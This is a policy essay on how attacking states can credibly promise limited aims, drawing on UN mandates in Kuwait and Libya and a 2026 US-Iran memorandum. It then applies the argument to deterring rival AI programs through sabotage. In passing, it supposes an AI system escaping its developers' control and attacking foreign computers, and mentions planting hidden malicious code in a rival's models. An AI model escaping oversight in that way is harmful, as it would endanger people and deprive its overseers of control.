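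Approval is stronger evidence of limited aims when it comes from states that would object to wider ones. Russia and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and both would usually object to an American war with wide aims. Suppose the Council approves half of the attackers with limited aims that seek its approval and one in ten of those with unlimited aims. In the example of the bombed weapons plant, approval would raise *p*, the probability that the attacker's aims are limited, from 0.4 to 0.77, and the target would accept the strike. Now suppose the attacker's allies filled the Council and approved nine in ten attackers with limited aims and seven in ten with unlimited aims. Approval would raise *p* only to 0.46, and the target would still resist.

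In *Securing Approval* (2011), Terrence Chapman similarly argues that voters learn most when a skeptical Council approves a war, and little when a habitual opponent blocks one. If the Council approved only 10% of attackers with limited aims and 2% of those with unlimited aims, a refusal would lower *p*, the probability that the attacker's aims are limited, only from 0.4 to 0.38.

Thompson and Chapman mainly study what bystanders and voters learn from approval. The target can learn from the same vote, but it also has more to fear afterwards, because approval brings the attacker troops, bases and money. Attackers can also buy votes or punish dissent. The United States cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against the use of force in 1990, and a vote given under such pressure is weak evidence of the attacker's aims.

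A mandate restrains an attacker only if exceeding it has consequences. Erik Voeten's *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005) argues that other governments impose those consequences. They disagree about how far a superpower may go, and none can achieve much by resisting alone, so they treat the Council's decisions as an agreed limit and cooperate less with a superpower that exceeds it.

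The arrangement works only while governments expect one another to respond. In early 2003, Turkey's president objected that an invasion of Iraq lacked UN approval, and the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkey. American forces still took Baghdad in about three weeks.

### Kuwait in 1991 and Libya in 2011

The Security Council authorized force against Iraq in November 1990, after Iraq occupied Kuwait, and against Libya in March 2011, when Muammar Qaddafi's army was advancing on rebels in Benghazi.

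| | Kuwait | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Resolution 678: 12 for, 2 against, China abstaining | Resolution 1973: 10 for, none against, 5 abstaining, including Russia and China |
| Purpose | Get Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area | Protect civilians, without a foreign occupation force |
| Sign that the job was done | Iraqi troops had gone | Civilians were no longer under threat |
| Main ground force | A coalition army of more than half a million | Libyan rebels |
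| Fate of the ruler | Saddam Hussein stayed in power | Rebels overthrew and killed Qaddafi |

Resolution 678 gave Iraq 47 days to leave Kuwait. By waiting, the coalition gave Iraq time to dig in, which is the kind of sacrifice Thompson has in mind, though the United States needed much of that time to bring in more troops. Coalition aircraft began bombing on 17 January 1991, and the ground attack followed on 24 February. President George H. W. Bush stopped the ground attack after 100 hours, with the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and American units about 150 miles from Baghdad.

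In *A World Transformed* (1998), Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that occupying Iraq would have meant "unilaterally exceeding the United Nations' mandate". They also expected their Arab partners to desert the coalition, and they didn't want to govern Iraq or see it break up. Any of these reasons might have been enough, so their decision can't be attributed to the mandate alone. Bush did care whether Saddam stayed in power, and on 15 February he had publicly urged Iraqis to force him out.

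The resolution's wording was loose enough to permit more. It allowed "all necessary means" to restore "international peace and security in the area", and in 2003 the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, relied on it and two later resolutions to justify invading Iraq. The prospect of losing his partners probably restrained Bush in 1991 more than the text did, which fits Voeten's account.

The mandate didn't persuade Saddam to leave Kuwait, but the coalition's limited aims may have influenced how he fought. James Baker, the US secretary of state, met the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz in Geneva on 9 January. Baker recalls in his memoir that he warned Aziz that the US would seek to remove Iraq's government if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. The threat could work only if Iraq believed that the US wasn't already seeking to remove its government. Iraq had chemical weapons but didn't fire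 them at the coalition, although fear of nuclear retaliation could also explain this.

In Libya the limit lasted only a few months. President Obama said on 28 March 2011 that widening the mission to include regime change "would be a mistake". In mid-April Obama, British prime minister David Cameron and French president Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that it was "impossible to imagine a future for Libya with Qaddafi in power". NATO kept bombing Qaddafi's forces until rebels killed him in October.

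The intervening states argued that they had stayed within Resolution 1973. It authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, and Qaddafi's army was the main danger to civilians. NATO said it would continue its campaign until he stopped attacking civilians, pulled his troops back to their bases and let aid through. It also denied targeting him personally. Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, agreed that NATO had kept to the mandate.

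Russia and China replied that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to help one side win a civil war. France admitted dropping weapons to rebels. In April Qaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, but the rebels rejected it because it left him in office. South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, also accused the interveners of abusing the resolution to change the regime, and his complaint is harder to dismiss than Russia's or China's because South Africa had voted for the resolution.

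A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the limited intervention in Libya had "drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change" by the summer of 2011. If so, the UN Security Council may have judged the interveners' aims correctly when it authorized force that March. A vote can only screen out attackers that already have wider aims, not those that adopt them later.

The Council also could not easily withdraw its permission. The legal scholar David Caron called this problem the "reverse veto" in 1993. If a resolution has no end date, a permanent member that wants to keep fighting can veto any attempt to withdraw the authorization. An end date, like the 90-day limit in the US Senate's 2013 draft on Syria, would make the attacker ask again before continuing. Brazil, which had abstained on Libya, proposed in November 2011 that the Council monitor how states used their mandates.

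The states that intervened in Libya did face diplomatic consequences, but only later. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Syria's government for its violence against protesters, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Russia also had an ally and a naval base to protect in Syria, and might have vetoed the resolution anyway. Either way, the prospect of losing later votes had not stopped the interveners from helping to overthrow Qaddafi.

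### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 without a Security Council mandate. Pakistan, which borders Iran and stayed neutral, helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated talks on a wider agreement. Its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced a deal on 14 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), President Trump signed it at Versailles on 17 June and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran.

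The memorandum promised Iran much more than the assurances of June 2025 had. In its first paragraph, the United States and Iran and "their allies in the current war" declared an end to military operations. The two states also agreed not to start a war or any military operation against each other, and not to threaten or use force (Geo News, *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US*, 2026). They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal on Iran's nuclear program and the end of sanctions.

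The order of the steps mattered as much as the pledge, because the US forces already near Iran could resume the attack at any point in the negotiations. The United States was to lift its naval blockade within 30 days, but to withdraw its forces from Iran's "proximity" only within 30 days after a final deal. It promised not to send more forces in the meantime, according to China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026).

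The memorandum provided for some outside backing. The two states were to set up a mechanism to monitor compliance, and a binding Security Council resolution was to endorse the final deal. But neither existed when the presidents signed, and the published terms didn't require Pakistan to act if either president broke his word. Israel, the other attacker, said the deal didn't bind it (Sim, 2026, *The US and Iran publish their official agreement. Here's what's in it*).

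Fighting resumed two weeks after Sharif's announcement. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and struck back. By 29 June both sides had agreed to stop, according to an American official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. Negotiators met in Doha the next day. But the following week, attacks on three Qatari and Saudi tankers led the United States to bomb Iran again, and Iran attacked American military facilities in the Gulf states (The News International's *Trump declares US-Iran ceasefire over, agrees to keep* (2026)).

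On 8 July Trump called the ceasefire "over". American forces hit 90 targets that night, in a wider area than before, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). Two days later Trump said the United States and Iran would keep talking, while Iran's UN envoy warned that Iran would not be bound by the memorandum of understanding if American violations continued (Press TV, *Iran UN envoy warns country won’t be bound by MoU*, 2026).

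The text was part of the trouble, because it required Iran only to use "its best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage. The two sides could easily disagree about whether an attack on a ship was a breach. The terms on shipping also did not specify how the United States could respond to a breach, so the two sides could disagree about whether U.S. strikes were a response to a violation or themselves violated the ban on force.

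### From Pakistan to Qatar

Qatar and Pakistan had mediated together since June, when they announced a roadmap to a final deal between the US and Iran (RFE/RL, *US, Iran Agree On Roadmap Toward Reaching Final Deal, Mediators Say*). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. By autumn Qatar was running the indirect talks, and a several-day round ended on 2 November without a breakthrough.

Under Iran's seven-step plan at that point, the United States would end its blockade, let Iran sell oil and cancel new sanctions, while Iran would reopen the strait. Iran would return to nuclear talks only after verifying that its conditions were met, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*. Trump had rejected the plan in September, so Iran shortened it until both sides could carry it out within two days. A shorter exchange leaves each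 side less time to cheat partway through, but it does not protect against an attack three months later.

On 20 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran wanted an agreement that would ensure "there was no further war". He asked for guarantees that Washington was serious before going further. Trump replied that Iran wanted a deal, but not one "that's acceptable to me" (Al-Monitor's *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026)). Araghchi also insisted on keeping enriched uranium in Iran, so better guarantees alone might not have produced an agreement.

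Qatar has since drafted an interim deal, described in Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026). The United States would lift the blockade and unfreeze some Iranian money, and Iran would let international inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an existing arrangement with Oman that Washington opposes.

On 3 December Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House to make sure they gave Iran the same message. Qatar talks mostly to Iran's civilian leaders and its national security council, while the United Arab Emirates has a channel to the head of the Revolutionary Guard. Using both intermediaries can reach more of a divided government, but they can also convey different versions of the promise.

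Some Iranians seem to want a mediator who can do more than carry messages. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran asked UK national security adviser to help reopen US peace talks*, a source close to the national security council told the Telegraph that Iran needed a mediator "on the same level as America that can pressure them". Iran had reportedly approached Jonathan Powell, Britain's national security adviser, but the British government denied holding such talks. The source also wanted someone to tell the Americans that they had lost, which is an advocate's role rather than a guarantor's.

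As of 5 December there was no deal. Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, but a Revolutionary Guard naval commander said the same day that the strait remained closed and vowed to break the American blockade (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

### Why guarantors are scarce

In *Committing to Peace* (2002), a study of civil war settlements, Barbara Walter argues that an outside guarantor needs its own interest in upholding the deal, enough force to punish a violator, and a way to show that it would use that force. Hardly any state has enough force to punish the United States for a violation.

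The guarantor must also be willing to punish a breach. Suppose an attacker would gain 40 by breaking its promise, and the guarantor could make it lose 60. The guarantee works only if the attacker thinks the guarantor is more than two-thirds likely to act. But if the guarantor would lose 30 by punishing the attacker and only 10, in reputation, by letting the breach pass, it will probably let it pass, and the attacker can work this out beforehand.

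Qatar is in roughly this position. It could threaten to close the American base at Al Udeid if the United States attacked Iran again. But Qatar relies on American protection, and Iran has fired missiles at it.

A Security Council resolution would not fill the gap, because the United States could veto any attempt to enforce it. The Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal in Resolution 2231, and Trump left the deal three years later without any penalty from the UN. A resolution could do more about sanctions, because once the Council ends its own sanctions, it normally needs a new vote to restore them, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2231 had an exception, known as snapback, that let a party to the deal restore UN sanctions despite a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. Russia and China disputed the result, and Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*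 (2026) describes a deeply divided Council as an obstacle to the relief promised in the memorandum.

Even a guarantor that keeps its word may not protect the target. In 1839 the great powers, including Britain and Prussia, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Germany, Prussia's successor, invaded Belgium in August 1914. Britain went to war in response, but Germany still occupied most of the country for four years.

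A great power can more easily guarantee a smaller ally's restraint. Israel depends on American weapons and interceptors, so Washington could make an Israeli attack on Iran much harder to sustain by withholding them. The memorandum named the two sides' allies, but Iran would have learned more from a public American promise to withhold weapons if Israel attacked first.

### Monitors, escrow and foreign troops

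Monitors can establish who broke an agreement, even though they can't punish anyone. In *Peace Time* (2004), a study of ceasefires between states, Page Fortna found that peace lasted longer when agreements included measures such as demilitarized zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. These measures work partly by stopping accidents and disputed incidents from restarting a war. An observer mission in the Strait of Hormuz might have helped in June 2026 if it could have traced a drone within hours, though it would have helped less if either government had been looking for a reason to fight.

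Escrow means leaving something valuable with a third party until both sides have done what they promised. The United States and Iran used it in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis in Tehran. Under accords that Algeria mediated, the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England. After Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money, much of it to repay Iranian debts.

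In the same accords, the United States promised not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, "directly or indirectly, politically or militarily". Nobody held a deposit to secure that promise, and in 2026 Trump told Iranians to take over their government.

To back a promise of restraint, the attacker would have to deposit something of its own with a third party, which would give it to the target if the attacker broke the promise. The attacker must stand to lose more than it would gain by breaking the promise. A large enough deposit may be possible for a promise not to seize a few islands, but no government is likely to deposit enough to offset the value of toppling an enemy. The third party must also be able to resist pressure, which Qatar did not do in 2023 when it was holding $6 billion of Iran's money.

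Foreign troops on the target's territory make an attack riskier because the attacker might kill them. But they may protect little more than their own camp, as Russian troops at Shayrat did in 2017. Troops can also leave. UN peacekeepers stood between Egypt and Israel for a decade until President Nasser told them to go in May 1967, and Israel attacked less than three weeks later.

Iran would have particular difficulty hosting a foreign force because its constitution forbids foreign military bases, even for peaceful purposes. International inspectors are easier to accept, and their presence at a nuclear site could make an attacker hesitate, though the attacker can warn them to leave first. Russia might be willing to send technicians, but the partnership treaty it signed with Iran in January 2025 doesn't oblige it to defend Iran.

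## Could any assurance persuade a state that its AI program faces only delay?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper predicts that states would attack any rival about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. The paper proposes turning the threat of such attacks into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that made a "bid for dominance" could expect its rivals to sabotage its program, first with covert operations and cyberattacks, then, if those failed, with strikes on its data centers.

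MAIM's threat of sabotage deters only if the target expects the sabotage to stop once it gives up its bid for dominance, so MAIM depends on a coercive assurance. The target must also expect that the attacker won't use the delay to build superintelligence itself. That second concern hardly arose when the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, because the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas a state that sabotages a rival's AI program may take the lead by doing so.

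*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends MAIM, gives reason to doubt that a state would believe a promise only to delay its AI program. It argues that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" and that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. But a state that gave up its own bid for ASI would have to trust its rival not to make one. The paper proposes keeping both programs visible and open to sabotage, so that neither state has to rely on trust. This works only while both states can still carry out the threat of sabotage, and a state that has just been attacked may be less able to.

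Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months after they wrote this, a much wider attack killed Iran's supreme leader. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by MAIM's creators, describes the framework as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. The essay was aimed at Americans, but a Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted more than a delay.

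Secrecy is a further difficulty, because a target can't get an assurance from an attacker it can't identify. If its training runs keep failing, it can't tell whether one rival wants to slow it down or several want to ruin it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require the target to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage deters no matter who is behind it. That may be true of the threat, but it doesn't help the target learn the attacker's aims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that an attacker might plant hidden malicious code in the target's models, or claim to have done so. The target might then distrust its own models for months after the sabotage had ended.

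### Ladders, locations and inspections

Hendrycks and his coauthors proposed that states make MAIM more stable by agreeing on an escalation ladder, building data centers away from cities and opening their programs to inspection.

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of responses, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, missile strikes and broader hostilities. If a target knows the order, it has less reason to mistake a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. But an attacker with unlimited aims could also start with a cyberattack, so the target can learn little about its aims from the early steps. A ladder also describes how force will increase, but to work as an assurance, it would have to state just as precisely what the target must do for the attacker to de-escalate.

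Building data centers in remote places would reduce the number of people killed in a strike, and so reduce the pressure on the target to retaliate. It would also make an attack easier to interpret, because a missile that hits an isolated data center is probably aimed at the AI program. But the target has to make this change, and where it puts its data centers reveals nothing about what the attacker wants. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into AI programs and sabotage them without missiles. A government would probably leave its program this exposed only if it already believed its rivals' promise to stop.

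Inspections are the most useful of these measures. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. If inspectors confirmed that the target had stopped, a sincere attacker would know it could stop too, and an insincere one would lose an excuse to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the MAIM plan is circular, because it relies on the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections the attacker can't tell when to carry out the threat. Inspecting only the target would also reassure only the attacker, so inspectors would have to visit the attacker's data centers to reassure the target as well.

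### When a believed promise still fails

In the example of the bombed weapons plant, the target lost 10 by accepting a strike from an attacker that really would stop there. Call this loss *L* and leave the other figures as they were. If *p* is again the probability that the attacker's aims are limited, the target expects to lose *Lp* + 100(1 − *p*) by accepting and 70 − 30*p* by resisting. Accepting is better only when

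*p* > 30 / (70 − *L*)

| Loss from accepting a truthful "delay only" strike (*L*) | Accepting is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 0.86 |
| 40 or more | No value is high enough |

The costly signal in the original example raised *p* from 0.4 to 0.77. That is just enough to persuade the target when *L* is 30, but not when *L* is 35. The target loses 40 if it resists a limited attacker, so once *L* reaches 40, the target does at least as well by resisting, even if it is certain the attacker is telling the truth.

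This result assumes that resisting would recover some of the lost time, for example by also setting back the attacker's program. If the target would lose the same time whether it accepted or resisted, the delay would add equally to both losses in the limited case, and the threshold would stay at 0.5. An attacker can therefore reassure a target more easily if the target can't retaliate against the attacker's data centers, but MAIM is supposed to leave both sides capable of such retaliation.

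*L* depends partly on how close the race is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China was about six months behind the United States. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays a program by at least six months. A delay that long would erase a six-month lead even if the attacker kept every promise.

A delay that takes away a country's lead may therefore not be a limited aim, since limited aims leave the target's future power largely intact. How much power the target loses depends on how fast frontier AI advances during the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the most dangerous period to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year". At that speed, a program that stopped for six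 months would miss five years' worth of research at the old pace.

If progress is more gradual, a state can more easily accept a truthful assurance that its program faces only delay. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing and new weapons would need factories, so a few months' lead in AI might take years to become a military advantage. A country that had fallen behind might also steal its rival's models. Under these conditions, *L* might stay near 10, and an assurance could work about as well as it does for any other weapons program.

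Whether an assurance could persuade a government depends on how fast its leaders think AI will advance. Delaney notes that a larger number of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believed that would find it very hard to accept a delay to the American program. The slogan also gives China a reason to doubt an American promise that a Chinese program faced only delay.

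### How would the attacker know when to stop?

A promise to stop sabotage when the target stops its bid for dominance is useful only if both sides can recognize such a bid. Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, which he describes as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

Wildeford and Delaney object that no step in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could gradually increase its computing power and hand more research to AI without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, so companies may be partway to the red line.

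Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They didn't specify how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. States could also discuss their limits as the technology changed, and early acts of sabotage could show where those limits were.

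This is a good reply for threats, because a state that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well back from it. After the first act of sabotage, however, the attacker wants the target to stop something it is already doing, and the target needs to know how much it has to stop. If the line is vague, an attacker that is dishonest or only nervous can keep deciding that the target hasn't stopped.

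An honest attacker might also be unable to tell whether the target had complied. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. According to MIRI, developers themselves can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge both the model's abilities and its room for improvement from a distance.

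Suppose a sincere attacker reviews its intelligence every month, and each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the target has resumed its AI program. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72 percent, so even a target that complied fully would probably face more sabotage. If inspections cut the monthly error to 1 percent, the yearly chance falls to 11 percent. Inspections could help more here than evidence of good intentions, since the attacker was already sincere.

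Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made a related criticism in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and could easily misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but poor visibility still gives a target reason to doubt that sabotage would end when it should.

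The credibility of an assurance also depends on how quickly a recursion could reach superintelligence. The critic David Abecassis argues that it could happen within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, an attacker that waited for proof would act too late, so it would have a strong incentive to break any promise not to act on suspicion.

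MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Other states could detect a breach more easily and would have longer to respond. But the target would have to give up much more, including uses of AI that threatened nobody. A clearer limit could make the promise to stop more credible while making *L* too large for the target to accept.

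### Is stopping any better than being stopped?

Rehman and his colleagues also questioned whether the target would have a reason to comply. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that a target that halted its own work would be about as badly off as one that was attacked, because it would lose its program either way. Even with a perfectly credible promise, the target would have nothing to gain from stopping, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

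Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should direct their threats at especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a target could keep the rest of its program. Suppose the whole program is worth 100 to the target, sabotage would destroy all of it, and complying would reduce the chance of sabotage from 0.8 to 0.3. The target should give up anything worth less than 50, so it would give up automated research worth 30 but not the entire program.

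That answer is weaker if sabotage can only delay a program. MIRI notes that developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games on AI that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both programs slowed but continued. In the example, if sabotage would take only 40 from the target instead of 100, the target should give up only what it values at less than 20, and it would keep its automated research.

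The limits of sabotage make a "delay only" promise easier to believe. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A target that agreed would conclude that a conventional attack probably couldn't end its program, whatever the attacker wanted. But the target would also expect another attack whenever it rebuilt.

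MIRI thinks an attacker would probably have to threaten targets outside the AI program to make the threat severe enough. This raises Pauly's assurance dilemma again, because a state that fears for its power grid or armed forces has more reason to doubt that the attacker cares only about AI.

Better defenses could have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. If a rival hardened its data centers despite warnings and offers to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a frightened state with limited aims would also have good reason to harden its data centers, so hardening may be poor evidence of a bid for dominance.

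Delaney put the chance that MAIM will delay AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He multiplied a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American-controlled superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then sabotage the American program, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are personal estimates, and the combined chance is low even though he considered each step more likely than not.

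### What if the attacker paused too?

An attacker could make a delay much easier to accept by stopping its own program for as long as the target's was stopped. Delaney argues that China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged the American program while racing ahead with its own. If China offered to limit its work too, the United States would have more reason to negotiate.

Suppose a one-sided delay would mean a loss of 40 for the target, so no promise could persuade it. If the attacker paused too, the target would keep its place in the race, and *L* might fall to 15. The target would then accept if *p* were above 0.55. The pause would also be evidence of limited aims, because an attacker that wanted to overtake the target would be giving up its chance. If the pause were as informative as the costly signal in the original example, *p* would again reach 0.77, and the target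 would accept.

However, the target would need a way to check the pause. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that verifying a promise about AI means confirming both that the known systems meet its terms and that no secret ones exist. Ruling out secret systems is harder, and might require one state to track much of another's computing hardware. States would also worry that inspectors could pass secrets to their own governments. Mechanisms built into chips to enforce limits might help with this, but could take several years to develop.

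An attacking government would also have to control its own AI companies. In the United States, private firms make most of the key decisions about AI development, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the current president is unlikely to bind them under an international agreement. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. China might therefore treat an American company's refusal to pause as a broken promise by the US government.

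### Restarts, stages and shared benefits

The two sides could agree beforehand when the target may resume its AI program. This would give the target a way to check an otherwise open-ended promise of "only a delay." A fixed date would be clearest, but it might arrive before anyone knew how to control the AI. The restart could instead depend on a safety test, but the attacker might then block it by insisting that the target had failed.

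The terms of the restart could also help show why the attacker acted. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, warns that a rival could use AI to dominate others or could lose control of it. An attacker worried only about loss of control could let the target recover the lead it had before the attack, once the target's program was safe. An attacker that wanted the lead for itself would find this very hard to accept. But an attacker worried about domination might also refuse, even if it had no wish to dominate anyone, so a refusal would not prove that its aims were unlimited.

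Staged demands would let each side risk less at a time. The attacker could ask the target to stop automated AI research for a month, stop its own in return, and discuss limits on larger training runs only if both had complied. This follows Kydd's model of trust, in which states begin with issues small enough to risk. But a month matters when a lead may be only about six months, so even the first step might seem too dangerous. The stages would also have to cover similar work on both sides, because a month without automated research would set one country back more than the other if only one relied on it heavily.

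MIRI sees promise in combining threats with credible assurances that states will share AI's benefits. A target that received new medicines or access to advanced models during a pause would lose less by accepting it. But the attacker could cut off access to models on its own computers within seconds, so the target would prefer a copy that it could run itself. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply remove many of its safeguards. An attacker that feared misuse would be reluctant to hand over the weights.

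Patell and Guest also propose that the United States place AI chips in a country it doesn't control, to back a promise not to use superior AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States could still use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An attacker could do the same to back a promise to end its sabotage or keep its own program paused.

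Patell and Guest describe two ways such a deposit could fail to make the attacker keep its promise. Powerful AI could make its owner so rich that losing a deposit worth billions of dollars no longer mattered, or so strong that it could take the chips back by force. They also warn that a leader who means a promise today may change their mind once dominance is within reach. Evidence of current restraint would do little to remove that fear.

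A joint inspection team from both countries, perhaps with members from a third, could support several of these arrangements. It could monitor the pause, certify when the restart conditions were met, and tell the chips' host country about a breach. It could also investigate failed training runs, which might otherwise look like sabotage. Both governments would have to give the inspectors access before a crisis, because setting up inspections after an attack could take longer than the delay itself.

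Mazarr would avoid threats of sabotage and have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that neither would trust the promise on its own, so he would also disperse and protect data centers. In the earlier example, suppose that the target loses 30 from a delay if the assurance is true, and that dispersal cuts its loss from trusting an attacker with unlimited aims from 100 to 80. The target then accepts when *p* is above 0.5, rather than 0.75.

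Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also favors resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Greater resilience would make each state less dependent on its rival's promises but would also make MAIM harder to carry out. Governments therefore have to choose between keeping their programs vulnerable, so that rivals can stop them if necessary, and protecting them, so that rivals have less to gain from an attack.

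### What have Washington and Beijing promised?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage includes a promise not to attack the other side's data centers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement still called it AI.

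After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would not protect an AI program, because humans can decide to sabotage one.

The United States was also tightening its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions among the things that could test relations after the meeting. Chinese leaders may see these restrictions as a milder attempt to delay their program, with no announced end. A promise to end any sabotage would mean less to them if the chip restrictions stayed in place.

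The incident channel could still help in a crisis. The telephone line between American and Russian forces in Syria worked best when both sides wanted to avoid an accident and could soon check what they were told. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers abroad, both governments would probably want to establish quickly that nobody had ordered it. Suspected sabotage would be harder to resolve, because a guilty government could deny involvement as easily as an innocent one.

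Berkowitz notes that the governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. They could start by agreeing to report any AI system that escaped its developers' control and to answer questions within a few hours about unexplained failures at large data centers. If they also shared technical records, the state whose data center had failed could check those records instead of relying only on the other government's word.
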